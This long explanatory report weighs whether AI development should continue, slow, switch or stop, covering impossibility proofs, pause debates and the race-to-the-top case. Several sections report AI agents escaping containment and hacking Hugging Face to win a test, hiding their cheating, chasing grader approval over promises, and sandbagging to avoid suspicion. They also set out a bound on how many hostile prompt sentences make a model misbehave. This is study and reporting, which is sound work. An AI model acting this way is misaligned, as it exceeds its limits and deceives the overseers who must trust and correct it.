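# Continue, slow down, switch or stop: AI research when some researchers believe current systems cannot be made safe

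## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of this work happens at frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Some researchers inside and outside these companies believe that the kind of system now being built cannot be made safe, at least with known methods or in the time available. They disagree about what their field should do in response.

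Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described a dilemma that many safety researchers at AI companies feel. If they stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place", but if they continue, they "risk participating in enormous harm themselves". The harm Benton means would come from superintelligence, which is AI much more capable than any human at nearly all mental work. The companies hope to reach it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Benton fears that the resulting systems will have different aims from any human overseer and abilities that people cannot effectively constrain.

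Both halves of the dilemma depend on claims that could be false. People who worry about less conscientious successors assume that a company can readily replace a researcher who refuses. Those who worry about taking part in harm assume that safety work inside a company doesn't reduce the danger by more than it adds. How much weight either worry deserves depends on what exactly is unsafe about the systems, which starts with how companies make them.

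### How a current system is made

Today's leading AI systems run on neural networks, programs made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. A training algorithm, not a person, sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the network's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

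Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of data, much of it text from the internet. In pretraining, they feed passages to the network and have it predict what comes next. After "The capital of France is", for instance, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that "Paris" becomes more probable. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world because that knowledge helps with prediction.

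A base model continues text. It does not reliably follow instructions or finish a job, so developers train it further, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person who picks the better of two answers, a program that checks whether code works, or another AI model that compares the behaviour with written principles.

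Developers then connect the model to software that gives it a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. With these tools it can work as an agent. A user sets a goal, and the system plans, acts, takes in the result and plans again, with little human oversight.

In this report, "current architecture" means large neural networks pretrained to predict text and then trained by reinforcement learning to act as agents. Engineers often use "architecture" for the layout of the network alone, but here it includes the training method, because much of the worry is about training.

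Nobody writes an AI system's aims into it line by line. AI is "grown more than designed", as OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind*. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside a trained network, as neuroscientists can in a brain, but they cannot fully describe how the whole network works. Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, is therefore largely experimental. Developers train a model, test it, and infer from the results how it will act in untested situations.

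### Three meanings of "cannot be made safe"

People who say that current systems cannot be made safe may mean that it is impossible in principle, with known methods, or in the time available, and each claim suggests a different remedy.

Impossibility in principle means that no method would work. Some people apply this claim to every design, because they believe any mind as general as a human one will form purposes of its own, which makes perfect alignment a mistaken goal. On that view, a different architecture would not help, and the choice is between never building such a mind and living with the risk. Others apply the claim only to the current architecture, which makes changing the design the obvious answer. On either view, more years of work on aligning the current architecture would delay the danger without removing it.

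The claim about known methods is weaker and has more support inside the companies. Pachocki describes two main ways of training a model to behave well and finds a weakness in each. Rewarding good behaviour can fail in situations unlike those covered in training. Good tendencies can also come from pretraining, but later training towards very hard objectives can distort them. People who agree that the remedy is research can still disagree about where to do it and on which models. Pachocki also says that there is no satisfactory theory of how models carry their training over to new situations, and that researchers are unlikely to find one soon without help from more powerful AI. If so, developing the missing safety method may require using systems whose own safety is in question.

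A researcher who thinks time is the obstacle can be fairly hopeful about alignment and still be alarmed. Suppose, for example, that reliable methods need four more years of work and dangerous systems are two years away at today's pace. Halving the pace of capabilities research would put dangerous systems four years away, which is just enough time if safety research keeps its speed. But if half of safety progress comes from studying ever stronger models, that half would slow too. Safety research would then run at three quarters of its old speed and need five years and four months. Capabilities research would have to slow to a third of its current pace, at which point both would take six years. If alignment is impossible in principle, no slowdown would provide enough time.

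### The options

The field as a whole could take four courses.

- Continue: frontier companies go on developing the current architecture, and careful developers try to stay at the front, where they can study the strongest models and influence how others build them.
- Slow down, also called pacing: companies or governments deliberately limit how fast capabilities advance, without halting progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes pacing as taking adequate time to align and safeguard each model, with outside evaluators to confirm it.
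- Switch: researchers and funders move their effort from the current architecture to one they expect to be easier to make safe.
- Stop: governments forbid the most dangerous work. The ban might cover all training above some size, or only superintelligence.

These options can overlap. A government could ban superintelligence but let companies continue developing less capable AI, and a slowdown could give researchers time to switch approaches.

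An individual researcher can also leave, which, unlike the other choices, needs nobody's agreement. A company that slows down alone may lose its position. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the companies' own version of Benton's dilemma, in which they either slow down and risk falling behind or press ahead and risk losing control.

### Harm reduction and prohibition

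Two terms from drug policy help to sort the arguments. Harm reduction means accepting that a dangerous activity will go on and trying to make it less harmful. The International Harm Reduction Association (IHRA 2010) applied the term to policies and programmes whose primary aim is to reduce the damage that drugs do to health and to social and economic life. Harm Reduction International's *What is Harm Reduction?* makes it an important condition that nobody has to give up drugs to get help. The standard example is needle and syringe programmes, which give people who inject drugs clean equipment at little or no cost so that fewer catch HIV or hepatitis from shared needles.

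Prohibition means forbidding the activity by binding rules and enforcing them, as with a criminal law against selling heroin. Governments often combine the two approaches. Since 2001 Portugal has not treated possession of drugs for personal use as a crime, but the police still confiscate the drugs and refer the person to a commission that encourages treatment.

The case for letting careful people continue AI research is a harm-reduction argument. Its premise is that someone will build these systems anyway, so it is better that cautious people take part. Stopping is a form of prohibition. Slowing down falls between the two, since it accepts that development will go on but may need binding limits to work. Switching resembles substitution treatment, in which a doctor prescribes methadone to a patient dependent on heroin.

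The comparison is loose, and the differences mostly count against continuing. Safety researchers at a frontier company often help to make the product, whereas a nurse who hands out clean needles does not supply the heroin. Pachocki notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the field's concrete advances in alignment, was also key to training the early AI assistants. And much of the damage from injecting falls on the person who injects, but an AI system that escaped control would harm people who never agreed to the risk.

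### From the 2023 pause letter to 2026

The public argument over these options took shape in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The signatories said they did not want to halt AI development in general. They cited human cloning as a precedent for restraint, along with gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The letter drew more than 31,000 signatures, but the labs kept training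 larger models.

In September 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised it in *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023). He wrote that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what a pause was, whether one was possible, or whether it would make matters better or worse.

Nobody defended the simple six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. One objection was that computer chips would keep improving while training stopped, so companies would make one large jump when the pause ended instead of smaller steps that researchers could study. Another was that the most safety-minded companies were the most likely to comply and would fall behind the others.

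Some participants proposed different timing for a pause. In what Alexander calls a surgical pause, the leading developers wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, when there are better models to study, and then use their whole lead to work on safety. If China were two years behind, the West could pause for slightly less than two years. But nobody may know when that moment has come or how long the lead is. David Manheim preferred a pause lasting until governments had set up a regulator for the most capable models. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended a total stop. The argument for stopping is strongest if an AI system could deceive the regulator or do damage even during testing.

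Nora Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, argued against any pause. She predicted that illegal labs would appear, that the least safety-conscious researchers would work, perhaps remotely, for labs in countries without a pause, and that safety research would have to wait for government approval. She also thought alignment was going fairly well, since developers had taught language models to refuse offensive requests. Others replied that a model could learn to say pleasant things to the people with power over it while keeping different goals, so its polite behavior proved little, and the participants did not settle the point.

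Manheim concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values, and that people who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause. Alexander's view also depended on predictions. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, but thought a century without AI would more likely than not end in catastrophe or steep decline. He was therefore willing to try a well-timed or regulatory pause, but wary of a permanent stop. The five positions in his summary did not include switching to another architecture.

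For some time the heads of the frontier companies were closer to Belrose's side on the practical question. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By June, Quartz (2026) reported, Anthropic was saying that the world should have the option to slow down or pause for a time. On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace, citing the speed of recent progress and an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's position within nine hours.

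Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone effectively, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His position is close to the case for a surgical pause, and he believes the time for one has come.

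## Why some researchers think current AI systems cannot be made safe

Amodei's case for a slower pace assumes that another year or two of work on current models could make them much safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this work would fail because of how developers make the systems.

### Training selects behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares, like Pachocki, start from the fact that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. The online *Resources for Chapter 2* of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, add that such systems break many of the assumptions people make about human inventions.

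Training rewards a system for its behaviour, so two networks that behave identically in training get identical scores, even if one is honest and the other is honest only when someone may be checking. The scores therefore cannot steer training towards the honest one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple example. Researchers rewarded an AI agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead, which earned the same reward until the researchers moved the coin.

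Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection. Selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with sweeteners containing almost no energy. The taste matched what selection favoured only in the conditions where it evolved.

Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a system capable enough to understand that it is in training. If its aims differed from its developers', it could best achieve them by behaving well until people could no longer correct it. Developers would then see good test results whether or not the system shared their aims. You On AI's *Grown, Not Crafted*, a reader's guide to the chapter, adds that tests only show how a system behaves under the conditions tested, and that those conditions matter less as the system enters new environments. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to get only one try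 with superintelligence, so they want governments to ban it.

Critics reply that natural selection is a poor model for training. Developers choose the data, test the model at many stages and train it again, whereas no one guided evolution by inspecting brains or changing the environment when the results looked wrong. A pretrained model has also been trained on a great deal of text about what people mean by honesty, so later training may only need to bring out what it has already learned. Developers would still need a way to confirm this. The argument from training shows that good behaviour leaves a system's aims uncertain, but researchers can only learn from experiments how far those aims will usually be from the intended ones.

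### Agents with aims of their own

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is concerned specifically about AI agents. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) warned that they may deceive people, try to preserve themselves and escape human control.

The argument starts with reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for doing well at its tasks. An agent working on a long task does better if it keeps running, has access to more computers and avoids interruption. Training on many long tasks can therefore strengthen a tendency to seek these things, even if developers never reward them directly. The agent only needs to learn that it can't finish a task once someone switches it off, which doesn't require feelings or a wish to live.

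On this account, the problem comes from agency rather than intelligence. A system could know a great deal without pursuing goals in the world, and Bengio is trying to build one. He told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the companies "offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). But he also said he was confident that people can create AI that demonstrably stays under their control, so his complaint is limited to the current architecture and the methods available for it.

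### Can anyone control a more capable mind?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that people cannot control sufficiently advanced AI, whatever its design. He argues that to control a system, people must be able to predict what it will do, understand its reasons or check its decisions, and that they can do none of these when the system is much more intelligent than they are. For example, someone who could predict every move of a champion chess program could play as well as it does.

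The chess example also suggests a reply, because a beginner who cannot predict the program's next move can still predict that it will win, and can unplug the computer. Control may require only that people can foresee the outcomes they care about and keep the power to intervene. The unpredictability of individual decisions does not show whether people could keep that power over a superintelligence, which is a serious question.

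Yampolskiy also appeals to mathematics. He and Mario Brcic compiled proofs that certain questions about AI systems have no general answer. Many such proofs rest on Rice's theorem, a 1950s result about computer programs.

### What Rice's theorem proves

Rice's theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about what a program does, such as "Does this program ever print the letter X?" If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then by the theorem no single procedure can answer correctly for every program. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to alignment.

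They assume that someone has written a program, the judge, that checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input. They then imagine a verifier that would take the code of any AI model and report whether the judge would accept every output the model could ever produce.

No verifier can correctly classify every model as aligned or misaligned, because someone could write a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. The model could then produce an unacceptable output if the verifier reports "aligned" and behave perfectly if it reports "misaligned", so the verifier would be wrong either way.

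The proof concerns a verifier that must be right about every possible program, including programs designed to defeat it, and it applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Real computers are finite, so an engineer could in principle test every input, but there are usually too many to test in practice. A 300-bit input, about 37 characters of ordinary text, has 2³⁰⁰ possible values, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

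None of this rules out building a safe program and proving that it is safe. No procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, but anyone can see that a program that only counts to ten will stop. Engineers can choose to write programs they can check. In the 2024 preprint of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo and colleagues say that the lack of a general test does not make a provably aligned AI impossible. They recommend building systems from parts with proven properties instead of training a system first and trying to align it afterwards.

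Melo and colleagues also give an example that works with any model that always finishes its calculation. The judge checks each answer before the system releases it. If the judge rejects the answer, the system gives a harmless standard reply instead, so it can never release an answer that the judge would reject. An agent runs in a loop and might never finish, so they would also limit its number of steps.

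The judge is the weak point in the construction by Melo and colleagues. A programmer could write one in minutes for a chatbot that must never print a certain word. But a judge for an agent that runs a company's computers would have to recognise every harmful plan, including plans whose harm appears months later. Writing that program is most of the alignment problem. The construction does not show how to do it, although Rice's theorem does not show that it is impossible.

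*The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further, claiming that under general conditions the impossibility results hold even if people accept a small margin of error, and that the combined case is airtight. This is meant to answer people who say that nobody needs perfect safety. However, results that rest on Rice's theorem are about checking all possible programs, and allowing a margin of error does not extend them to one program that engineers designed to be checked.

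Großmann (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He accepts that the mathematical limits describe the worst case and that developers can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. But he thinks a general guarantee should be judged by the worst case, because it must also hold in rare situations. Even a system that fails only once in a million tasks will fail 1,000 times a day if it performs a billion tasks a day. How much those failures matter depends on whether a single one can do irreversible damage.

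Großmann treats alignment research as risk control that will never be finished, but he does not conclude that it is worthless. He criticises the idea that society can solve alignment once and then resume AI development safely. He also points out that well-behaved systems can behave badly as a group.

### A theorem about language models

Rice's theorem is about programs in general. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a result that applies much more directly to language models. It concerns whether a user can make a well-behaved model misbehave by choosing the right prompt (the text given to the model).

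They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. They then treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability the model gives to each possible text, P₋ is an ill-behaved source and P₊ is a well-behaved one. The number α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before anyone enters a prompt. Training a model to behave well makes α small.

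Two more numbers matter. The first, β, measures how strongly each sentence from the ill-behaved source reveals where it came from. The second, γ, is a negative score, and the ill-behaved source's average score never rises above it, whatever the prompt. The theorem states that if α is greater than zero, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, where ε is any small positive number. The required length, in sentences, is

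(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

Each sentence typical of an ill-behaved source raises the probability the model assigns to the text coming from that source. After enough such sentences, the model continues in the same style.

In experiments with Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If log(1/α) is 18, the ill-behaved source starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives (18 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about 4.3, so five sentences are enough for an attack. Developers can lengthen the attack by making bad behaviour rarer, but only slowly. If further training made the ill-behaved source a thousand times rarer, an attacker would need only 1.4 more sentences.

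Wolf and colleagues also tested the prediction on Llama 2 13B chat, a model that Meta had trained to be helpful and harmless. They used a copy trained to misbehave as a stand-in for the model's ill-behaved source, which nobody can extract. From their measurements they estimated that the original would start to misbehave after about three sentences, and it did so at a similar length. They conjecture that training from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would partly cancel the benefit.

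The theorem assumes that the model's weights stay fixed, that the attacker can freely choose the prompt, and that the two sources remain distinguishable as the text gets longer. If training removed the bad behaviour completely, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply. The result also covers only the model itself. A company can limit the length of prompts or put other checks around the model, and Wolf and colleagues recommend methods that control a model while it runs.

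The theorem describes what a hostile person can get a model to do with a prompt. It doesn't cover how the model acts when nobody is attacking it, so it doesn't prove that language models have dangerous aims. The danger is greater for agents because they read web pages and messages written by strangers, any of which can serve as the hostile prompt.

The mathematical results do not settle whether current AI systems can be made safe. They do give developers reason not to expect a universal test for alignment, and not to rely on making bad behaviour rare when they face determined attackers. Researchers have to observe current systems to find out whether they pursue aims that their developers did not intend.

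### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of OpenAI's test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026), the models were trying to steal information that would help them do well on a test. OpenAI called it an unprecedented cyber incident.

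The evaluation group METR investigated the attack and described it as a "misalignment incident". Großmann quotes one of the agents, which wrote while working that the attack was outside the intended scope of the task, but that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. It decided to continue. Bengio told the Security Council that AI agents had also altered their answers to hide their cheating.

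The incident matters because at least one agent correctly stated what its developers intended and then did something else, so the problem was not simply misunderstanding. This is what one would expect from the argument from training. OpenAI had trained the models both to succeed at tasks and to respect limits, and when the two conflicted, the models pursued the task at the expense of the limits.

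The incident is weaker evidence for the more frightening predictions. The agents sought a good test result, which is close to what they had been told to achieve, and the accounts do not describe a lasting plan to gain power or resist correction. A single incident is also little evidence of how often such things happen, but this was not the only one. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar announcements about a week apart, PBS reported, and both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. According to an opinion column in Newsday, a July study by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that every new model the institute had tested for cheating had attempted it.

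### Models that learn to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, have more systematic evidence about where such behaviour comes from. During reinforcement learning, a model could learn to seek the grader's approval instead of doing what the developers want. The two kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

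The researchers separated them by changing what the models had learned about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job.

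| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern, breaking more promises in the right-hand condition. The late version followed the grader in both conditions. Each percentage comes from about 300 trials.

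The researchers found a similar trend, on average, across 14 coding evaluations that used harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. On average, its behaviour shifted by 86 percentage points towards what it had learned the grader wanted, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

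These results support Bengio's claim that reinforcement learning can give agents aims of their own, though the aim here is narrow. They also suggest that the usual way of correcting unwanted behavior may not work. Developers normally add training examples in which the behavior earns a low score, but a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks on those examples too.

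However, the o3 versions were not finished products, and the experiment does not show what effect good safety training would have had on them. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and some models recognised the set-up as a test, which makes the measurements harder to interpret. More ordinary evidence comes from Anthropic's safety documentation for its Claude Mythos model, which describes a case where a model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

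### Evidence that present methods work

Most conversations with current models go well, which is also evidence about their safety. Some people who work with the models every day say it is hard to get them to act badly at all, as in the online discussion *It’s really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*. Participants in that discussion still disagree about what they are seeing, and one warns against treating every false statement by a model as a lie.

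Training on written principles shapes a model's character, but the effect can weaken when circumstances change. Großmann describes a 2026 study in which Shen and colleagues tested models that Anthropic had trained to follow its written principles. Organisations of several such models met business goals better than single models did, but their solutions scored worse on ethics.

Auditing has also improved. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible", and METR independently reviewed their work. The report covers much weaker models than those of late 2026 and predates the break-outs of summer 2026.

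More recently, AI systems have begun to help fix alignment failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that developed ways to reduce ten known failures, and compares them with 28 human researchers who each had at least a year of experience in AI safety and had written a paper on the failure in question. If agents can do such work reliably, safety research could speed up along with capabilities research, which would weaken the claim that there is too little time.

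The experiment covered failures that researchers already knew how to measure with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. Both may miss a model that hides its aims well. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the o3 results suggest that problems may return with such training.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers the risk from existing models low, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. Yet in September 2026, when a colleague resigned in protest, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

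The two judgements are compatible because they concern different systems. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* explains that Hubinger's main worry is recursive self-improvement, which he says is "happening faster than we thought". A method that works on today's models could fail on their successors, and developers might have little time to notice. The 10 per cent figure is a personal judgement, not the result of a calculation. It carries some weight because Hubinger knows the methods well and has professional reasons to speak well of them.

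Paul Christiano was long known for believing that AI would advance fairly gradually and that researchers could make it safe. But in September he said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce that risk, which suggests he thinks it can be reduced.

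### What surveys of researchers show

The views of a few prominent people may not be typical. The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. More than half thought the alignment problem was harder than other problems in AI. The survey dates from October 2023, before companies had agents that could work for a day on their own.

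*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find the source of the disagreement. They fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Of the whole sample, 78 per cent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. That idea is central to Bengio's argument, which many of the unworried experts may therefore never have considered.

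AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally did not believe current alignment research was on track to solve the problem, or that existing research programmes covered the possible approaches well. This is the most direct survey evidence on whether present methods will suffice, because the respondents work closely on that question, but people who choose to work on alignment were probably already worried about it.

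Newer polls are small. In July 2026, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh asked a panel of 14 researchers about alignment and invited readers of an online forum to answer the same questions (*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, 2026). A panel of that size can show which questions people disagree on, but it is too small to show what the field as a whole believes.

### Which claim the evidence supports

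The evidence best supports the claim that known methods are not enough. Models from two leading companies broke out of test environments, reinforcement learning made o3 more responsive to its grader than to its developers, and the head of alignment science at Anthropic says the company has no plan for superintelligence. These facts show that developers cannot yet give good reasons to expect their methods to work on much more capable systems, but not that today's chatbots are about to cause a catastrophe.

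None of this shows that safe AI is impossible in principle. The theorems rule out universal tests and, under certain assumptions, complete protection against hostile prompts, but they allow for systems designed to be checked. The narrower claim that nobody could make the current architecture safe is harder to dismiss, because training leaves a system's aims uncertain and reinforcement learning can push them in the wrong direction. But the clearest experiment left out safety training, so it cannot show that every form of safety training would fail.

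Whether there is enough time to make current systems safe depends mostly on forecasts of AI progress. If AI systems soon do most of the work of improving AI, an effective safety method that is two years away may arrive too late. Hubinger and Christiano both take that possibility seriously. The work on automated researchers gives some reason for hope. A good next test would be to train the repaired models with extended reinforcement learning and see whether the failures come back.

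## The case for continuing: safer work by careful developers

A person can accept that known methods will not make much more capable AI safe and still want careful companies to carry on building it. The reasoning is the harm-reduction argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build powerful AI, whatever any one company does.
2. How dangerous it is depends on how its developers build it.
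3. Careful developers at the frontier build it more safely than others would, and they lead other companies to take more care.
4. If the careful developers withdrew, the total risk would therefore rise.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has defended this case for continuing. In January 2026 he called humanity's passage to powerful AI "inevitable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he argues that the odds of disaster from building AI are not fixed like those of a dice roll (Amodei 2026). Whether people lose control of a model, for example, depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

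In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Care reduces the danger only if the current architecture can be made safe. If it can't, a careful company will end up with the same disaster as a careless one.

The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the careful company does not speed up the race too much. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20 per cent without the company, and its methods and example cut this to 15 per cent. But it also makes rivals hurry, which leaves less time for safety work. If the hurry raises that 15 per cent by a fifth, to 18 per cent, the company has still helped, but an increase of a third would bring the risk back to 20 per cent and cancel the benefit. Nobody has measured either effect, so the dispute is largely about which is bigger.

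### How the race to the top works

In a race to the bottom, companies cut corners on safety because their competitors do. Amodei thinks competition can also push companies to be safer, which he calls a race to the top.

The simplest way for a careful developer to help other companies build safer models is to publish its safety methods. If it publishes a way to shape a model's behaviour or block its misuse, rivals can use the method without paying for the research.

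Recruitment puts pressure on rivals, who fear losing good people. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice he calls X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few people have done this, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media, since a company that loses business or good publicity to a rival's safety practice has a commercial reason to copy it.

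Finally, careful developers can influence policy. Amodei expects detailed public analyses of risk to improve society's oversight of AI. A company that already follows a safety practice also shows lawmakers that other companies could do the same.

Mowshowitz likes the hiring example but says that candidates who want to work at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may name X because it is the right thing to say. Other companies would then get a false idea of how much X matters to recruits. The example is also Amodei's own account, and he gives no figures for how often rivals changed what they did.

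Amodei admits that there is "a real tension" in the strategy. The leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to give up the lead. He argues that Anthropic is currently running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practice, and drawing its rivals into both. For anyone who thinks, as he does, that even Anthropic's standard of safety is far too low, the improvement in safety practice does not justify speeding up the race to superintelligence.

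### Evidence that rivals followed

The best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of written safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first company framework to name dangerous capabilities a model might acquire and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, count 11 other companies that have done so since. They add that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

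Some companies copied safeguards as well as written policies. To meet its own policy, Anthropic built classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. These programs screen what users type and what the model answers. According to Anthropic, some other companies now use similar classifiers against biological weapons.

The order of events does not prove that Anthropic caused all this. Governments were also pressing for safety frameworks, and 16 companies promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. But a competitor's working example probably made that promise easier to make and keep. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

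Another kind of evidence is whether Anthropic's principles cost it money, because an example that costs nothing puts little pressure on anyone. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reported that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Amodei gave these examples in reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed nine ways Anthropic seemed to be betraying its aims, including $500 billion in deals for computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that Amodei's examples were expensive for the company, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act as it did.

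On 30 November Anthropic went further and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence against the common assumption that investors will punish any company that slows down.

### Access, lost benefits and authoritarian states

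Defenders of continuing also argue that safety researchers need to study the strongest models. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. A company that stopped developing models could still study its old ones, but it would learn less and less from them about the systems its competitors were building.

This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to frontier models, but a weaker one for building them, because researchers could have access without working for the developer. Anthropic now gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's. The newest model is also worth studying only if researchers have time to learn from it before the next one is released.

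Waiting also deprives people of AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

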